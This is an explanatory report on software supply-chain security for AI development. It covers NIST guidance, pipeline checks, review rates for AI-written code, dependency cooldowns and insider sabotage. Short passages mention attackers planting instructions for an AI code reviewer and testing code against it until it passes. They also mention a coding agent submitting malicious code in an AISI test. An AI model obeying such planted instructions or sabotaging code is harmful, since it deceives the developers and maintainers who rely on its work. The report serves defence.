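The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects this advice in its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). The latest draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), sorts the practices into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing software with few vulnerabilities, and responding to the vulnerabilities that remain. The framework describes outcomes, leaves the choice of tools to each company, and is explicitly not a checklist, so two companies can both follow it and do quite different things.

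Version 1.2 of NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* adds practices for improving over time and for delivering reliable updates. Public comments on it closed in January 2026. In May 2026, the project's web page still listed version 1.1, from 2022, as final.

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) extends version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework to AI models. It adds tasks that ordinary software doesn't need, such as protecting training data and weights. The table lists some of its recommendations in the order a developer would meet them.

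| Stage | What SP 800-218A asks for | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Look for signs of poisoning and tampering before using the data | High |
| Collecting data | Record where the data came from, and which data has no known origin | Medium |
| Choosing an existing model | Verify its origin and integrity, then scan and test it | High |
| Training | Separate the environments, limit each component's access, and watch for exposed passwords | High |
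| Storing weights | Keep them apart from the training data, and restrict and monitor access | High |
| Saving the model file | Consider a file format that is less able to carry malicious content | Low |
| Testing | Test for vulnerabilities, and again after retraining or adding data | High |
| Releasing the model | Publish hashes or signatures for the model and its documentation | Medium |

The priorities come from NIST's earlier publications and from specialists, many of whom gave their views at a workshop in January 2024. They are expert opinion, and some are debatable. For example, NIST gives safer file formats a low priority, although switching from pickle to safetensors takes little effort and removes one method of attack. Scanning models for backdoors is far harder, yet it gets a high priority. NIST accepts that developers can't fully track how data and training shaped a model's weights,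 and asks them to document what their secure practices don't cover.

SP 800-218A also does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems. The firm with the hotel assistant could follow the guidance while training its model and still give the finished assistant permission to cancel every booking.

### From advice to automatic checks

DevSecOps builds security checks into every stage of development and operation, mostly as automatic steps in the CI/CD pipeline. NIST would like automated tools to do most of this work for AI models. At the hotel firm, a change might go through these checks:

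1. A lock file fixes the version and hash of every dependency, so the installer rejects anything else.
2. The pipeline can download packages only from a registry that the firm has approved.
3. The job that tests proposed changes has no publishing rights and shares no stored files with the job that makes releases.
4. Credentials expire within minutes, and a scanner looks for passwords left in the code.
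5. Each build runs on a fresh, isolated machine.
6. A second person approves the change and the release.

Each check would have hindered an attack described earlier. The lock file would have kept the malicious LiteLLM release out of the firm's build, and an approved registry would have blocked the untrusted servers that coding agents accepted in experiments. If the registry held only reviewed packages, it would also stop most slopsquatting. Separate permissions would have helped Trivy and TanStack, which both ran strangers' code with the project's own rights. But these judgments are made in hindsight, and an attacker who met one of these checks might have tried another route. They are therefore weaker evidence than a comparison of similar companies with and without the checks.

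Pinning exact versions also makes earlier reviews more useful. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recounts a January 2026 demonstration by SafeDep in which a harmless script named a dependency without pinning its version. A reviewer would find nothing wrong, because nothing malicious existed yet. If an attacker later published a malicious version of the dependency, the script would fetch it without any change to its own files. The paper concludes that pinning would prevent this with almost no effort from the script's author.

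The evidence for automatic malware detection is better. Guo and colleagues explain that harmless and malicious packages often call the same functions, so a detector has to judge what the code is for. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports two 37-day trials of a detector for Python packages. In the first, it examined 91,949 packages from PyPI and averaged 2.48 correct alarms and two false ones a day. Over the whole trial, that is about 92 correct alarms and 74 false ones, which a small team could check.

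The second trial covered 1,596 packages used by a large software company. The researchers made the detector much more sensitive, allowing false alarms on 10% of harmless packages, but the company had only 1.24 false alarms a day to examine. A company can use a more sensitive detector than a registry can because it has far fewer packages to check. Trials like these measure false alarms better than missed attacks, since nobody has a complete list of the malicious packages.

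### Flaws in code written by AI

NIST treats AI-written and human-written code alike because it assumes developers check all code before using it. The rule is sensible, but ordinary tests are a poor substitute for a security check. They mostly confirm that a program does what its users want, so a login page can pass them all and still let in an attacker who types unexpected input.

Two of the experiments described earlier found that coding agents chose vulnerable versions of packages more often than people did, and that security warnings in the prompt helped only against the danger they named. A general request to write secure code would therefore probably help less than a specific one. Both results concern the choice of packages, so neither gives a general rate of vulnerable code.

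Evidence on the general quality of AI-written code is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such code brought more technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) and needed more rewriting. It also cites a controlled experiment that found no penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI. Neither finding shows whether AI-written code is secure, because code can be easy to maintain and still insecure.

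Researchers studying vulnerable code should test whether each program works and then try to break into it. They should repeat the task with a security prompt or a scanner and report both results. Otherwise a prompt could seem to improve security by producing programs that don't work, such as a login page that keeps attackers out by rejecting everyone.

### Human review when output doubles

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month and attributed only part of this rise,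 an increase of about 1.5 times, to AI use.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

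The fall in human review looks worse in absolute numbers. If the percentages and the volume have about the same baseline, the number of pull requests that no other person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). A saboteur would have had many more chances to introduce malicious code unnoticed.

Yet the usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests the company merged fell from 91% before to 85% at the end, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the 14 days after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

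Flat revert rates are even weaker evidence about security. Developers revert a change when they notice a problem, and a good backdoor causes none that they would notice. The XZ backdoor was discovered only because it slowed failed logins. Accidental vulnerabilities also stay hidden for a long time. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports a median of about 71 months between the first vulnerable release of an npm package and publication of the flaw. The data on the company ends ten months after the order to double output, so most vulnerabilities introduced in that period could still be undiscovered.

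This result also comes from one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and pushed unusually hard for use of the tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers, and finds a smaller change. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

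In these projects, however, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests, and to 46% for the rest. Some of the rest probably also contained AI-written code that left no trace. Comments may have fallen because the code improved or because people stopped reading it closely, and the figures don't show which.

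Review time is no better a guide. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, possibly because the agents had narrower tasks. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, after the researchers controlled for author, month and size. A quick approval might reflect a careless review or a trivial change.

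### Waiting before installing a new version

Most supply-chain attacks through a new release depend on people installing it quickly. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had less than a week to do damage. Waiting seven days before installing new releases, known as a cooldown, would have protected most users from those eight. A seven-day cooldown did even better in Santos-Grueiro's replay of 41 malicious releases published with stolen tokens or accounts, keeping out 40. Woodruff's list was more varied and, LWN reports, included XZ.

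The Nx attack shows how short a malicious package's lifetime can be. According to *Dependency cooldowns*, a personal blog post, the attacker published the first malicious package at 22:32 UTC on 26 August 2025, and npm removed the packages within an hour of receiving a warning at 02:44 the next day. They were therefore available for between four and just over five hours. The table compares this with other cases.

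| Malicious release | How long it was available | Would a seven-day wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 2.5 hours | Yes |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Yes |
| Trivy's companion component, March 2026 | Nearly 12 hours | Not for projects that followed a moved label |
| XZ Utils, February 2024 | About a month | No |
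| PyPI package that stole Amazon credentials | More than three years | No |

The Trivy attack is an exception among the short-lived attacks because projects that followed the moved labels had no update to delay. To avoid the attack, they would have needed to specify the component by its hash.

Waiting to install a release prolongs exposure when that release fixes a serious flaw. Suppose the hotel firm waits seven days for every release, and Starlette 1.0.1 arrives with the fix for BadHost. For a week, anyone who has read the public notice could try to bypass the assistant's login checks. If four such fixes a year affect the firm, it spends 28 days a year exposed to published flaws. A one-day wait would reduce that to four days and, in Santos-Grueiro's sample, still keep out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. A seven-day wait would keep out four more but add 24 days of exposure.

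The firm can avoid most of this problem by exempting security fixes from the delay, as Dependabot does. Hex, a package manager for the Elixir language, automatically lifts the delay when someone has published a warning about the installed version. Both tools depend on a warning they can read. If a maintainer releases the fix before the warning appears, the exemption won't apply, and someone at the firm has to learn of the fix another way and install it by hand. That person also needs to confirm that the release is genuine, since an attacker with a maintainer's account could describe malware as an urgent fix.

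A week's delay matters little for flaws that nobody has published, because it is only about 0.3% of the 71 months that a typical npm vulnerability goes unpublished. The danger usually rises once attackers can read about the flaw, so exempting published flaws from the delay protects the firm when waiting would be most harmful.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who delay installing a new release rely on others to install it first and discover any malware. This is partly true, since a user reported the LiteLLM attack and another discovered the XZ backdoor. But according to LWN's summary of Woodruff's argument, security vendors and other researchers also detect attacks, and they can scan a new release without waiting for a victim. If everyone waited a week, scanners would still work, but ordinary users would discover attacks later.

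A registry could remove the unfairness by delaying releases for everyone. The community server gem.coop offers Ruby packages with a 48-hour delay, and Debian normally holds new versions in its unstable edition for two to ten days before moving them to testing. People who run the unstable edition still take the risk, but they do so voluntarily.

Few projects chose a cooldown when they had to turn it on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects adopted one in the ten months after Dependabot introduced the setting. Of the general delays that projects set, 64.3% were seven days. Automatic warnings from configuration checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. One project misspelled the setting and got no delay. Dependabot has since made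 three days the default, which will probably protect more projects than further advice would.

### AI that looks for flaws

AI can also help defenders find vulnerabilities before attackers do. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software automatically. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to look for flaws in important software. Such systems have many flaws to find. *Original Sin of npm* examined 1,077,946 packages and found that 21.6% had at least one known vulnerability in their dependencies. The median delay of 71 months before publication suggests that many more flaws are still unpublished.

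Counts of flaws found exaggerate the benefit, however, because finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install a fix. A maintainer has to confirm the report, write or check a patch and publish a release, and then every project that uses the package has to update. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research that found significant delays at each of these stages on npm. They also cite a study in which projects merged only about a third of automated pull requests for updates.

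Maintainers do much of this work and may be unpaid, as Lasse Collin was at XZ. If an AI system sends one of them 40 reports and each takes half an hour to check, the maintainer spends 20 hours before fixing anything. Reports that include a way to reproduce the flaw and a tested patch would save time. But a patch from a stranger needs careful review, because an attacker can earn trust by sending useful changes, as Jia Tan did at XZ. A maintainer with a long queue of helpful-looking AI patches could easily approve a malicious one.

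Faster discovery also makes cooldowns harder to manage. If AI finds many more serious flaws, companies will receive more urgent fixes and grant more exemptions from cooldowns. A programme like Glasswing should therefore be judged by how many fixes reach users and how much work each fix requires from the maintainer, as well as by how many flaws it finds.

Companies also use AI to review new code. The company that He and colleagues studied did so for 84% of its pull requests, though the researchers note that evaluation of automated reviewers has barely begun. An AI reviewer can read every change without getting tired, but attackers can test their code against the same reviewer until it passes. They can also put instructions for the reviewer in the code, as hackerbot-claw tried with Claude Code.

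### Saboteurs who have valid access

Many of these practices assume that the attacker is an outsider. Insiders already have passwords, and their changes come from an authorized account, as do those of a coding agent whose owner lets it publish software. A check that compared each release's publisher with earlier publishers flagged none of the 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher Santos-Grueiro could identify, because the attackers had used accounts that had published before. Scanning for known vulnerabilities also misses the saboteur's flaw, because it is new.

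Limiting what one person or agent can do alone is more promising. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) recommend separation of duties, approval procedures, access controls, audit logs and careful key management to protect against insiders. NIST suggests requiring several people to authorise access to model weights, and considering whether to block direct human access entirely. These recommendations are expert judgement, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang reviewed the literature without testing the controls.

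Separation of duties can prevent sabotage, because the author of a change can't also approve and publish it. Logs help investigators find the culprit and undo the damage, provided they are stored where the culprit can't alter them. Limited access reduces the harm that one account can do. For example, a training engineer who can't change the test scores would have more trouble getting a sabotaged model released.

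The same rules suit coding agents. The firm could give its agent a separate account that can propose changes but can't approve or publish them, so the log would also show which changes the agent made. A second agent running the same model would be a poor approver because it may share the first one's weaknesses. Human review can work. During AISI's test, a maintainer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted, but one rejection doesn't show how often reviewers would notice such code.

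Most of these controls would fail if reviewers approved code without reading it. The company's reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, though some of them may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. A company could test how well its reviewers read code by adding harmless imitations of sabotage to a sample of proposed changes and recording how many they caught. Someone would need to be ready to withdraw any that they approved.
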